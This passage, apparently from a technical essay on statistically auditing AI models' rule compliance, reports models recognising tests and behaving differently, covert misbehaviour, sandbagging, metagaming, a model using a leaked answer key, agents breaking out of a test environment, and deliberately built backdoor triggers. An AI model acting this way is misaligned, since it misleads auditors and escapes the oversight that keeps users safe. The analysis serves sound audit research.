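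Suppose the developer claims that the model passes at least 90% of the time, and the auditor suspects that the rate is 70%. The auditor starts with a stake of 1. Each verdict multiplies the stake by the probability of that verdict at a 70% pass rate, divided by its probability at 90%:

- A failure multiplies the stake by 0.30/0.10 = 3.
- A pass multiplies it by 0.70/0.90, or about 0.78.

If the true pass rate is 90%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78, which is 1 after rounding. If the pass rate is higher, the average is below 1. So when the developer's claim is true, the auditor can't expect to make money at any step, whatever happened in earlier steps.

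By Ville's inequality, if the claim is true, the probability that the stake ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. With δ = 0.05, the threshold is 20. Suppose the auditor stops as soon as the stake reaches 20. If the claim is true, the game is never favourable, so the expected final stake is at most 1. If the stake reached 20 more than one time in twenty, those cases alone would bring the expectation above 1. The auditor can therefore check the stake after every verdict and reject the claim as soon as the stake reaches 20.

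Three failures in a row bring the stake to 27, which is above the required 20. Passes shrink the stake. Ten passes from the start bring it to 0.08, and the auditor then needs six failures in a row to get above 20. If the true pass rate is 70%, the stake grows at an average rate that takes it to 20 in about 20 verdicts. At 80% it takes about 160. Between 81% and 90% the developer's claim is false, but the stake tends to shrink because the auditor bet on a failure rate that is too high. The auditor can adjust the assumed failure rate as verdicts come in, as long as each bet is fixed before its verdict is known.

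In this example, an ordinary test with exactly 20 verdicts rejects the 90% claim at five failures. The betting test, which lets the auditor stop at any time, needs six failures at the twentieth verdict, only one more than the ordinary test.

The auditor still has to choose the right unit to treat as an independent draw. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) treats survey respondents, not their individual answers, as the independent units. An auditor who bets on multi-turn behaviour should likewise place one bet per conversation or base each bet on the history of that conversation.

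### Two opposed hypotheses

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues use such bets in audits where the auditor searches for weak spots. They define a failure mode as a group of inputs on which the model's pass rate is below a threshold. The group must also make up at least a fixed share of the distribution, 5% in their experiments. They test two hypotheses in parallel.

The hypothesis being tested is that the model has no failure mode. At each step, the auditor picks a group, draws a random input from it, and bets that the model will fail. If the hypothesis is true, every bet is either fair or unfavorable to the auditor, so the auditor may pick groups by any method, including intuition. If the stake reaches 20, that is strong evidence that the model has a failure mode, but it doesn't identify the worst group.

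The auditor's hypothesis is that the search will succeed, meaning that from the m-th input at the latest, every group the auditor picks will be a failing one. The auditor tests this with bets that gain from passes, and the model passes the audit if the hypothesis is rejected. These bets can't begin before input m. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues prove that an earlier test would be no more likely to pass a good model than to pass a bad one by mistake, because an auditor who has found nothing yet might still find something at input m.

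Passing the audit is only weak evidence that a model has no failure mode. The auditor's hypothesis is false as soon as one group picked after input m meets the threshold, so a model can pass because the auditor looked in the wrong places. In the experiments, auditors with fixed sampling plans often passed systems that had a failure mode.

A pass certifies the model only if the auditor's strategy is "asymptotically consistent", meaning that whenever a failure mode exists, the groups the auditor picks eventually have a pass rate below the threshold. Under this condition, as m grows without limit, exactly one of the two hypotheses is true, and a pass implies that there is no failure mode. Random sampling combined with a method that gradually learns the pass rate for every kind of input can meet the condition. But the theorem holds only in the limit and gives no finite m that is sufficient. How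 fast the auditor learns depends on how complex the variation in pass rate is across prompts, so the auditor again needs a hypothesis class.

The test results for finding failures are encouraging. One experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions and a simulated model that was right at least 85% of the time except in chemistry, where its accuracy fell as low as 25% to 40%. An auditor who already knew where the failures were needed 15 to 25 verdicts to prove that a failure mode existed. An auditor who had to learn their location from the verdicts generally needed more, but did substantially better than the fixed plans.

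The second experiment used a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from 81 clinical notes. Its output matched people's judgments 88% of the time overall, and between 58% and 100% depending on the category. The adaptive auditor had no access to the categories but learned to concentrate on the weak ones. So an auditor can reach a conclusion from about 20 verdicts when the failure is severe and it has a good idea of where to look. A violation rate of 2% spread over all political prompts would take far more verdicts to establish.

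The guarantee also requires random draws from the chosen group. Prompts written by the auditor or a language model reflect the writer's idea of the group and are not random draws from it. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues say that the auditor should then describe the results in terms of the process that generated the prompts. A failure found this way is real, but the affected group may make up less than 5% of real use.

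### From an average to a maximum

Let V(s) be the probability of a violation in a conversation with a user who follows strategy s, where a strategy specifies what to write after every possible answer. The violation rate in real use is the average of V(s), weighted by how many users follow each strategy. But some users want the model to break the rule. They try several strategies and keep the one that works best, so the relevant number for them is the maximum of V(s). The weights also change in response to the model. If the developer blocks one strategy, people who used it move to another, so last month's conversations may be of little use for predicting next month's.

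A bound on the average violation rate still limits the rate within large groups. If the overall rate is at most 3.1%, a group that accounts for half of the conversations has a rate of at most 6.2%, and one that accounts for 5% has a rate of at most 62%. For a group that accounts for less than 3.1%, the bound is useless because all of the group's conversations could be violations, and deliberate attackers may well be such a group.

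No sample can bound the maximum failure rate over all strategies. If a model fails against exactly one of 10³⁰ strategies, chosen at random, an auditor who tries a million of them has a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of trying that one. Otherwise, the auditor gets the same record as from a model that never fails. Choosing strategies adaptively doesn't help if the results from the other strategies give no hint about which one is bad. With real models the results do contain hints, which is why searching works, but an auditor can't conclude anything from a search that found no failures without assuming something about those hints.

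By contrast, a single successful strategy gives a lower bound on the maximum violation rate over all strategies. If the auditor finds one that produces violations in 30 of 100 conversations, the exact interval for its violation rate is 21% to 40%, so the maximum is at least 21%. The 100 conversations have to be new ones, because the strategy that did best among many in the search probably had some luck there.

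The auditor can measure the maximum if the claim is limited to a finite list of strategies. Suppose the list has 100 entries and the auditor holds 59 conversations with each, 5,900 in total, without seeing a violation. The auditor can then state with 95% confidence that none of the 100 strategies succeeds more than 5% of the time, though this claim doesn't cover strategies outside the list. The auditor doesn't need to correct for making 100 tests. For the statement to be wrong, every strategy that succeeds more than 5% of the time must have produced no violation in its 59 conversations, and the chance of that is below 5% even if there is only one such strategy.

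### Claims about a named class of users

An auditor can specify the attacking people or programs instead of listing their strategies. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, a 2026 paper, represents attackers of different ability by different distributions over conversations. The weakest attacker sends unrelated harmful questions, a stronger one moves between related questions, and the strongest chooses each question based on the conversation so far. The paper computes exact intervals for the probability of a catastrophic answer under each distribution. According to the University of Washington's account, the lower bound for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model, exceeded 70% for cybercrime under one of these distributions. Each interval bounds an average over one simulated attacker's conversations, so a cleverer attacker could succeed more often.

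Recorded attacks by people can replace the simulation. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) uses them to set the risk score at which a monitoring program ends a conversation. With 99 recorded attacks and a target of 95%, this threshold must be strict enough to stop at least 95 of them before an unsafe answer appears. A new attack then has at least a 95% chance of being stopped in time, averaged over the random choice of recorded attacks.

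Their proof assumes that conversations are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, but the turns within a conversation don't have to be exchangeable. They give the example of drawing attackers at random from a fixed pool and letting each try as hard as possible. Each attacker may adapt at every turn, because that adaptation happens inside one draw.

An outside auditor can use the same design without access to the developer's safeguards. Suppose the auditor draws 200 people at random from a register of professional security testers, gives each an hour and a fresh account, and finds that 10 of them get the assistant to break the rule. The exact interval for the success rate is 2.4% to 9.0%. This result applies to testers on that register working alone for an hour, and it accounts for any strategy they might think of in that time, which no list of strategies could.

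The 9.0% limit doesn't account for what testers might tell each other. If one of the ten publishes a method that works, the next tester from the same register may succeed on the first attempt, and the limit no longer applies even to the people the auditor sampled from.

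## Rare failures and models that behave differently when tested

A failure that occurs once in a million uses has about a 0.1% chance of appearing among 1,000 random prompts. By the 3/m rule, an auditor needs about three million prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A product that gives ten million answers a day would produce about ten such failures daily. An auditor with enough money can send more prompts, but that helps much less if the model's behaviour depends on a condition that is rare in tests and common in real use, such as the absence of any sign of a test.

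### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

An auditor can sometimes forecast a rare failure from prompts that haven't produced one yet. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, base their method on the per-prompt violation probability, p(x). Two prompts may both draw only compliant answers in an audit, although p(x) is one in fifty for one of them and one in a million for the other. If the auditor can measure p(x), the highest values in a small sample show how quickly the worst case grows as more prompts arrive. The method has four steps:

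1. Measure p(x) for each prompt in the sample.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p(x)), which rises with p(x).
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, compute the share of prompts that score at least as high, and fit a straight line between the scores and the logarithms of these shares.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of prompts expected in use. The score at that point gives the forecast for the worst of n prompts.

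Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives the reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the far tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes, and the line is straight for one of them, the Gumbel distribution.

On such a line, the logarithm of the worst p(x) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a p(x) of 1 in 10,000, and the worst of 1,000 has 1 in 1,000. The base-10 logarithm has gone from −4 to −3, a factor of 0.75, so the next values are −2.25 for 10,000 prompts and about −1.7 for 100,000. The forecast is that the worst of 100,000 prompts will break the rule about 2% of the time.

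Jones and colleagues tested the method on several Claude models, using prompts that another model had written to obtain prohibited information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts came within one order of magnitude of the truth. In the test of only the worst prompt, across all sample sizes, 72% of the forecasts came that close, and 34% were too low. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make a model look safer than it is. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated the risk 72% of the time.

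The average error in the worst-prompt test was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the 28% of forecasts that were off by more than one order must have been off by at least 3.5 orders on average. But most of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error stayed below two percentage points.

These tests mostly computed the probability of one particular sentence from the model's token probabilities, which a black-box auditor may not have. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues estimated p(x) by sampling 100 answers per prompt, or 500 where failures were scarce. Their predictions of whether the worst prompt's p(x) would exceed 50% were correct 75% of the time. An auditor could do the same with 1,000 prompts and 100,000 answers, far fewer than three million. But the fit needs about ten prompts that fail at least occasionally, and 100 answers to a prompt will usually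 include no failures if its p(x) is well below 1%.

The method assumes that the audit and deployment distributions are the same, and Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when they differ. It also assumes that the worst prompts in real use are more extreme versions of the worst ones in the sample. If a failure has a separate cause, such as a password that unlocks it, the ten highest scores don't reflect it. The forecasts have no confidence interval, and nobody has checked them beyond a thousandfold extrapolation. An auditor can use them as a warning that a clean record won't last, but not as a guarantee that it will.

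### A condition that auditors rarely meet

Suppose the assistant is neutral with strangers but favours whichever party a user's stored profile mentions. An auditor's fresh accounts almost never have such a profile, but 10% of users do. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calls a condition of this kind a trigger, and proves how large an auditor's error must be when the trigger is rare in the audit. Let a be the share of audit prompts that contain the trigger, and b the share of real ones. The argument compares two models:

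1. One model never breaks the rule. The other breaks it exactly when the trigger is present. Their violation rates in real use are 0 and b.
2. The chance that none of m random audit prompts contains the trigger is (1 − a)^m. When that happens, nothing in the auditor's record can distinguish the two models.
3. The auditor therefore has to report the same estimate for both. Whatever the estimate is, its distance from 0 and its distance from b add up to at least b.
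4. The two expected errors then add up to at least b(1 − a)^m, so the larger one is at least half of that.

If the trigger occurs in 1 in 10,000 audit prompts and 10% of real ones, an auditor who tests 1,000 prompts has an expected error of at least 4.5 percentage points on at least one of the two models. Srivastava's bound, (b/4)(1 − a)^m, is half as large because he counts an error only when the estimate falls on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two models' rates. If the unsafe model breaks the rule on only a fraction of the prompts with the trigger, both bounds shrink in proportion to that fraction.

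With 30,000 prompts the bound falls to a quarter of a point, since the auditor will probably have encountered the trigger. Encountering it reveals the problem, but an outside auditor still can't tell how large the problem is without knowing how many users have such a profile.

The bound is large only because a and b differ. If the auditor could check a random sample of live answers, a would equal b, and with 1,000 answers the bound would be at most 0.02 points. The bound therefore quantifies the earlier problem of unrepresentative prompts and isn't a separate reason to distrust audits.

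### Triggers that an auditor can't guess

An auditor who thinks to test stored profiles can create accounts that have them. Srivastava's theorem for adaptive auditors rules out such guesses by using a random rule that puts each possible prompt in the trigger set with probability a, regardless of its content. However the auditor chooses m prompts, the probability that at least one is in the trigger set is at most ma, and the auditor's error on some model in the class is at least (a/4)(1 − ma).

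This formula no longer contains b, the share of real prompts with the trigger. A rule that ignores what prompts say can't distinguish who sends them, so on average the trigger set covers the same share, a, of real use. In the example above, the bound is about 0.002 percentage points, a thousandth of Srivastava's bound for random prompts. Srivastava points out this limit. The adaptive theorem alone therefore gives no reason to fear that a model could pass a thorough adaptive audit and then fail often in use.

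To get a large gap, he also assumes that trapdoor one-way functions exist. These are easy to compute forwards but infeasible to reverse without a secret key. Each input to the model has two parts, a message and a code, and the model breaks the rule whenever the function turns the code into the message. The deployment system holds the key, so it can attach the right code to every user's message and make the model break the rule every time. An auditor without the key can't feasibly find the matching code for a given message. The theorem also requires that the auditor can't compute the function forwards, because otherwise the auditor could pick a code first and compute the message that belongs to it.

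The secret matters most here. A random 100-bit password that the developer's app added to every message would have the same effect without any unproven assumption, since an auditor has practically no chance of guessing it. In both cases, someone has to build the trigger deliberately and ensure that real traffic carries a code that the auditor's traffic lacks. If the auditor uses the ordinary app instead of the developer interface, the app may attach the code automatically. The theorem describes fraud or sabotage, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a trigger.

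### Different models that pass the same tests

A model wouldn't need a secret code to behave differently when tested if it could recognise tests by ordinary signs. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) analyses this case using "normative indistinguishability", which means that two different hypotheses about a model's values predict the same distribution of everything the auditor can observe. One hypothesis might be that the assistant is always neutral, and the other that it is neutral only when it sees signs of a test. The paper's theorem is that no behavioural test can identify which hypothesis is true if both predict the same behaviour throughout the test.

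He illustrates this with a simulated agent that has to cross a bridge over lava. In all 1,000 test layouts the bridge has guardrails, but in real use only half of the bridges do. One agent avoids lava everywhere, a second needs guardrails to find its way, and a third takes risky shortcuts when it sees few guardrails. All three pass the test, so tests with guardrails can't distinguish the second agent, which is merely fragile, from the third, which has a different aim.

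The proof is very short because the theorem assumes most of what it concludes. Santos-Grueiro assumes that the hypothesis space contains two hypotheses that agree on every tested conversation and differ elsewhere. It is easy to accept that large neural networks can represent both. He also trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, to comply when the prompt openly signals a test, and its behaviour became less reliable when the prompt only implied one. So ordinary training methods can be used to deliberately produce a model that behaves differently when tested.

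The premise doesn't establish how often training produces such a model unintentionally. The theorem is the same whether one hypothesis in a trillion involves recognising tests or nearly all of them do. It rules out certainty, but an auditor may still have good reasons to find some hypotheses much more probable than others. It doesn't affect claims about averages over real use, because random sampling supports those without a hypothesis class. It does defeat claims about values, such as the claim that the assistant is committed to neutrality. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional limit, not a universal impossibility.

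He also bounds how far behaviour can differ between tests and real use. If I is the mutual information between the signs the model sees and whether it is in a test, the total variation distance between its behaviour in the two settings is at most √(2I). If the signs carry no information about the setting, the behaviour can't differ. The distance also can't exceed the total variation distance between the signs' distributions in the two settings, which can be a tighter limit. Suppose a model suspects a test on 16% of test prompts and 1% of real ones, and nothing else separates the two settings. Its violation rates can then differ by at most 15 points, whereas the √(2I) bound is 29 points. How serious the problem is for an auditor therefore depends on how often models recognise tests.

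### How often models recognise tests

To tell whether a model recognises that it is being tested, researchers examine what it writes, including its reasoning before an answer, or its internal activations. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects figures of both kinds from Anthropic's reports, and *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, adds another. OpenAI searched its o3 model's reasoning for such recognition on tests by Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation. Alt (2026) did the same in *SayDo* for models that either answer questions about a robot or control a simulated one.

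| Setting | Where the evidence comes from | Share with signs of recognition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems | Activations | 26% | Vishwarupe and colleagues |
| A test for destructive actions in coding | Activations | 16% | Vishwarupe and colleagues |
| Real conversations with Claude | Activations | Under 1% | Vishwarupe and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one alignment test | Written text | About 9% | Vishwarupe and colleagues |
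| Claude Mythos Preview, main behavioural tests | Activations | About 29% | *Evaluation Awareness* |
| o3, alignment tests | Reasoning | 2% early in training, 20.6% later | OpenAI |
| Robot tasks with a hidden hazard | Reasoning | 19% in single answers, 6% in continuous control | Alt |

The rows come from different models and methods, so small differences between them mean little. But the difference between tests and real conversations is large, and searching only written text probably misses much of the evaluation awareness. In June 2026, Anthropic described evaluation awareness in its Mythos 5 model as significant and not always put into words. Anthropic also reported that Sonnet 5 said significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested.

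The increase in o3 came during capabilities training, before any safety training, and the training tasks included no alignment tests. OpenAI also tracks a broader behavior, "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone might grade, reward or monitor it when this isn't part of the task. In samples of real use, people confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns and 0.01% of internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

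### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. The best evidence that recognition does affect behaviour comes from experiments by OpenAI and Apollo, which Vishwarupe and colleagues summarise. Covert misbehaviour increased when the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about being tested and decreased when they introduced such reasoning. In a different kind of case, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research, then found the answer key online and used it.

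In Alt's robot tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. This comparison is weaker evidence, because a blatant hazard could make a model both more suspicious and more careful. Alt doesn't think suspicion had a systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode, the model carried out a hazardous instruction because it guessed that the test called for it.

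OpenAI likewise found metagaming alongside both good and bad behaviour. Between the end of o3's capabilities training and its release, metagaming in a test about falsifying logs fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test of deliberate underperformance, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model in the log test now acts well for good reasons or has only stopped writing its metagaming down.

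GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows how a model's awareness of being tested can cast doubt on a headline result. After its agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its permitted target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a LessWrong forum post about what is apparently the same test, points out that Astra reasoned about its grading in at least half of the runs.

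Astra also stayed within bounds in the runs without such reasoning, which would be reassuring if its written reasoning were complete. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. According to the news site Transformer, Apollo, which also tested Astra, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment. That seems right about Astra's values, but the result still shows that Astra behaves much better than Sol under these test conditions.

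### What a measured rate still supports

Suppose a model recognises some share of the audit prompts as a test and keeps to the rule on all of those. The auditor measures a violation rate of 2%. The table shows what the rate would have been if the model had recognised none of them:

| Share of prompts recognised | If recognition is unrelated to the risk of a violation | At most |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 2.2% | 11% |
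| 29% | 2.8% | 31% |
| 50% | 4% | 52% |
| 90% | 20% | 92% |

The last column covers the extreme case in which every recognised prompt would otherwise have drawn a violation. The middle column may be too optimistic, though, since the prompts most likely to draw violations are often the most contrived. If the model recognises every prompt, the audit contains no evidence about how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, which is the case the worst-case theorems describe. Current models seem to be well short of this on most tests, and they still misbehave when tested. Black-box audits are therefore still informative about current models, though less so than their confidence intervals suggest, and they will become less informative if recognition keeps rising. Audits of the political rule may be less affected than the alignment tests in the studies above, because a question about rent control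 looks like ordinary use.

When a model can recognise tests, claims that it breaks a rule are much more reliable than claims that it doesn't. If recognising a test only ever improves the model's behaviour, the measured violation rate is a lower bound on the rate without recognition, and a violation that an auditor has seen is still a violation. By contrast, Vishwarupe and colleagues give an example in which a model schemes in 5% of test runs and the developer promises at most 10%. If tests suppress scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25%, so the promise is false although the test seems to confirm it.

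They also prove that an overall average can't reveal whether a model behaves differently in tests than in real use. If half of the prompts look like tests and half look like real use, a model that complies only on the test-like half scores 50%, and so does a model that complies half the time on both. The auditor therefore has to measure the two halves separately. Their audit procedure, TRACE, runs the same tasks in a test-like setting and a realistic one, then removes one cue at a time to see which ones matter. It doesn't require access to the model's internals. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 2% and 4%, an auditor needs about 1,140 prompts of each kind.

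It is hard to make the realistic version realistic enough. TRACE has people try to tell the two versions apart, but a model may notice features that people miss, and the comparison then understates how differently the model behaves when tested. Replaying real conversations, as in OpenAI's deployment simulation, should leave fewer signs of a test than inventing new ones.

### What access to internals would add

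Srivastava's theorem on white-box audits assumes the auditor has a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to predict whether the hidden trigger condition is on. The auditor runs the probe on prompts from real use and corrects the share of positive results for its sensitivity and specificity, using the same formula as for a judge's flags. This removes the main obstacle in the black-box theorems, because the auditor can estimate how common the condition is in real use without guessing what sets it off.

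The theorem assumes that the condition is either on or off and that the auditor knows the probe's error rates and has a random sample of real prompts. If the probe's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the auditor needs about 62,000 prompts from real use and as many from the audit to estimate the violation rate to within 5 points with 95% confidence. An auditor who can have answers from real use judged needs no probe and only 738 prompts for the same precision.

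The proof also contains a mistake. It averages violations separately for prompts with positive and negative probe results, then combines the two averages without weighting them by the number of prompts in each group. Suppose the condition is on for 10% of prompts, and the model breaks the rule on exactly those. With the same probe and unlimited data, the paper's formulas give a violation rate of 1.2% when the true rate is 10%. The estimate of how common the condition is remains correct, and an auditor would want that part. For example, a probe for test recognition could supply the share of recognised prompts needed for the table above.

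In practice, the weakest assumption is that the auditor knows the probe's error rates. To measure them, the auditor needs examples where it is already known whether the condition is on, and there are no such examples for an unsuspected trigger. If the auditor believes that sensitivity and specificity are 90% but both are really 60%, the auditor will estimate that a condition is on for 40% of prompts when it is on for only 10%.

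A probe's accuracy can drop sharply on new kinds of cases. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained probes to detect lies by four open language models. They measured the probability that a probe gives a random lie a higher score than a random honest reply, which would be 0.5 by chance. With full access and the most data, this probability averaged 0.99 for the kind of lie in the training data and 0.67 for new kinds.

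Even so, some access to internals helped. For the familiar kind of lie, 100 transcripts with activations from one layer gave slightly better results (0.92) than 3,000 transcripts without activations (0.90), and further layers added almost nothing. In a separate experiment with small classifiers, Goyal and colleagues had a dishonest developer report the model's response to a different input. Probes given only the final prediction detected this no better than chance, and access to internals helped considerably. For estimating the gap between two groups' average outcomes, internals made little difference, and more queries helped more.

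More access and more training data can also make probes less accurate. On one new kind of lie, in which a model under pressure picks a different answer from its usual one, probes for two of the models were at about chance when trained on the most data. Giving the probes access to more of the models' internals lowered their accuracy further.

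## Models that change after the audit

An audit's confidence interval applies to the version of the assistant that the auditor queried. Suppose the judge flags 20 of 1,000 answers in March and the developer updates the assistant in April. The violation rate of the March version is still between 1.2% and 3.1%, but users now talk to the April version.

The model's weights are only one of the things that can change:

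- **Weights.** In January 2026 Together AI, a company that hosts open models, began answering requests for one Mistral model with a different one of twice the size.
- **System prompt.** These are the developer's standing instructions to the model. The Grok assistant on X ran on altered instructions three times in 2025. Its developer blamed rogue employees for two of these incidents and a bad update for the third.
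- **Routing.** In August 2025 a fault at Anthropic sent up to 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to misconfigured servers.
- **Filters.** A developer can loosen a filter on the model's answers without touching the model.
- **Numerical precision.** A provider can save money by storing the weights with fewer bits.
- **Memory and learning.** Notes on a user's earlier chats alter later answers, and a model could also keep learning while people use it.

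A partial change can be hard to notice. If the assistant broke the rule in 10% of the misrouted requests and 2% of the others, the overall rate would rise only to 3.3%.

### How often models change

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) looked for such changes in commercial services. Some services return each token along with the log probabilities of the most likely candidates for its position. The method sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token of output. Even when the model stays the same, the log probabilities vary slightly with the hardware and with other requests processed at the same time. The method therefore collects several responses in each of two periods, averages each token's log probability within each period, and measures how far apart the averages are. The p-value again comes from shuffling the responses between the periods.

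At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year. The same schedule costs $146 with the test by Gao and colleagues, which compares samples of text. The cheaper method was also more sensitive, and could often detect a single step of fine-tuning. Its main limitation is that only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. (An endpoint is one model as one provider serves it.)

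Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, and 34 of the 37 were on models with published weights. The rate was about 0.3 for OpenAI, xAI and Azure combined and about 1.1 for the other seven providers. They found no changes at OpenAI, but with 6.9 endpoint-years of data, the 3/m rule only excludes rates above about 0.43 a year.

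Nobody has confirmed these 37 changes. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two declined to give details and two didn't reply. The count probably leaves out many small changes, because the researchers reported a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) describes a second method, which needs only the output tokens. It relies on "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. At temperature zero a model normally gives the same first token every time, but with a tie, tiny numerical fluctuations decide between the two tokens, and both appear over repeated queries. A slight change to the weights breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing. The method finds border inputs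 by sending short prompts three times each and keeping those that produce different answers.

This search succeeded on 78% of 131 endpoints. In a separate run, the researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year. One was the Together AI replacement, which the company had announced in its public changelog. The researchers chose mostly cheap endpoints, so the rate may not apply to the leading chat products.

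Neither method can show whether the first version was the promised one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares a service with a trusted copy of the promised model on the auditor's own computer. For each of 100 prompts, the auditor takes one answer from the service and 100 from the copy, scores every answer by how unlikely its tokens are under the copy, and notes where the service's answer ranks among the other 100. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so a surplus of high or low ranks reveals a difference. The prompts are ordinary user messages, sent once each, because a dishonest provider that recognised an audit could switch to the promised model until the audit ended.

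A test detected differences between two providers' versions of Llama 3.2 3B and the reference copy in more than 96% of runs. The test was poor at detecting models compressed to 8 bits, and it requires a local copy of the model, so outsiders can't use it when the weights are secret.

### Any change, or a change in compliance

These tests check whether anything has changed, not whether the assistant still follows the rule. When Zhu and colleagues tried the test by Gao and colleagues on one service, it reported a difference every time because the service left out a space at the start of each answer. That space is irrelevant to an audit of political neutrality. But a looser filter on political answers could double the violation rate without affecting the reply to "x". An auditor who monitored Grok through the developer interface would probably have missed the altered instructions, which applied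 to users of X.

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for a change in one chosen behaviour, such as toxicity. The auditor sends each prompt to the old version and the new one, and a scoring program rates both answers for that behaviour from 0 to 1. The auditor bets that the scores differ, as in the betting tests described earlier. A small neural network, trained on the pairs seen so far, chooses the bets.

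The test has a tolerance t, so trivial changes don't trigger it. If the network assigns the values u and v to the two scores, the stake is multiplied by (1 + u − v)/eᵗ. The distance between the versions is the largest average of u − v that any permitted network can produce. When that distance is at most t, the average multiplier is at most (1 + t)/eᵗ, which never exceeds 1. The earlier threshold of 20 therefore still keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5% or less.

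Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to weaken its safety training and saved ten versions along the way. With its tolerance set to zero and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time. It needed a few hundred prompts to detect larger changes. When the model had not changed, the test raised a false alarm in fewer than 5% of runs of 4,000 prompts.

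Another of their experiments shows why updates that seem unrelated to a rule can matter. They trained Llama 3 on several sets of ordinary tasks, and toxicity rose. A set that included describing code and detecting stereotypes produced the most toxic model, which was more toxic than a version that someone had deliberately trained to refuse less.

For yes-or-no verdicts, the distance in this test is proportional to the difference between the two violation rates, so the test also raises an alarm when an update halves the violation rate, unless the auditor bets only on increases. Richter and colleagues say that it isn't designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors, which ordinary prompts may never trigger. The test also needs a scorer, so the earlier problems with judges remain.

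### The price of comparing two versions

How many answers does it take to notice that the violation rate has risen from 2% to 4%? For an ordinary test with a fixed sample size, the number needed from each version is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the old and new rates. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. With 2% and 4%, this is 7.85 × 0.058/0.0004, which gives the earlier figure of about 1,140 answers per version. Smaller changes cost far more:

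| Rate rises from 2% to | Answers needed per version |
|---|---|
| 6% | 370 |
| 4% | 1,140 |
| 3% | 3,820 |
| 2.5% | 13,800 |

If the auditor knew the best bet in advance, the betting test would need about 900 pairs of answers on average to detect the rise to 4%. It would need more if a network had to learn the bet.

The size of the first audit limits every later comparison. An auditor with 1,000 answers from the March version needs about 1,220 from the April version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 4%. For a rise to 3%, the chance is at most about 62% however many new answers the auditor collects, because the estimate of the March rate is too uncertain. If the developer has retired the March version, the auditor cannot collect more answers from it.

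Reusing the March prompts can greatly reduce the number of prompts needed for the comparison. Suppose the old version always failed on one prompt in fifty, and the new version fails on those and on another one in fifty. The auditor then only has to look for prompts whose verdict changed, which takes about 400 prompts. Reuse doesn't reduce the number if every prompt is equally likely to fail. The auditor also has to be confident that the developer, whose servers received the old prompts in March, hasn't trained the new version on them.

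If the judge is a commercial chat model, it may also change between the two audits, so an apparent rise from 2% to 4% could come from a stricter judge. The auditor can avoid this by using an open model with fixed weights as the judge, or by having the current judge relabel the March transcripts.

An auditor who runs a test every month at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Correcting for this by dividing the 5% by twelve raises the number of answers required from 1,140 to about 2,000, but an e-process doesn't need this correction.

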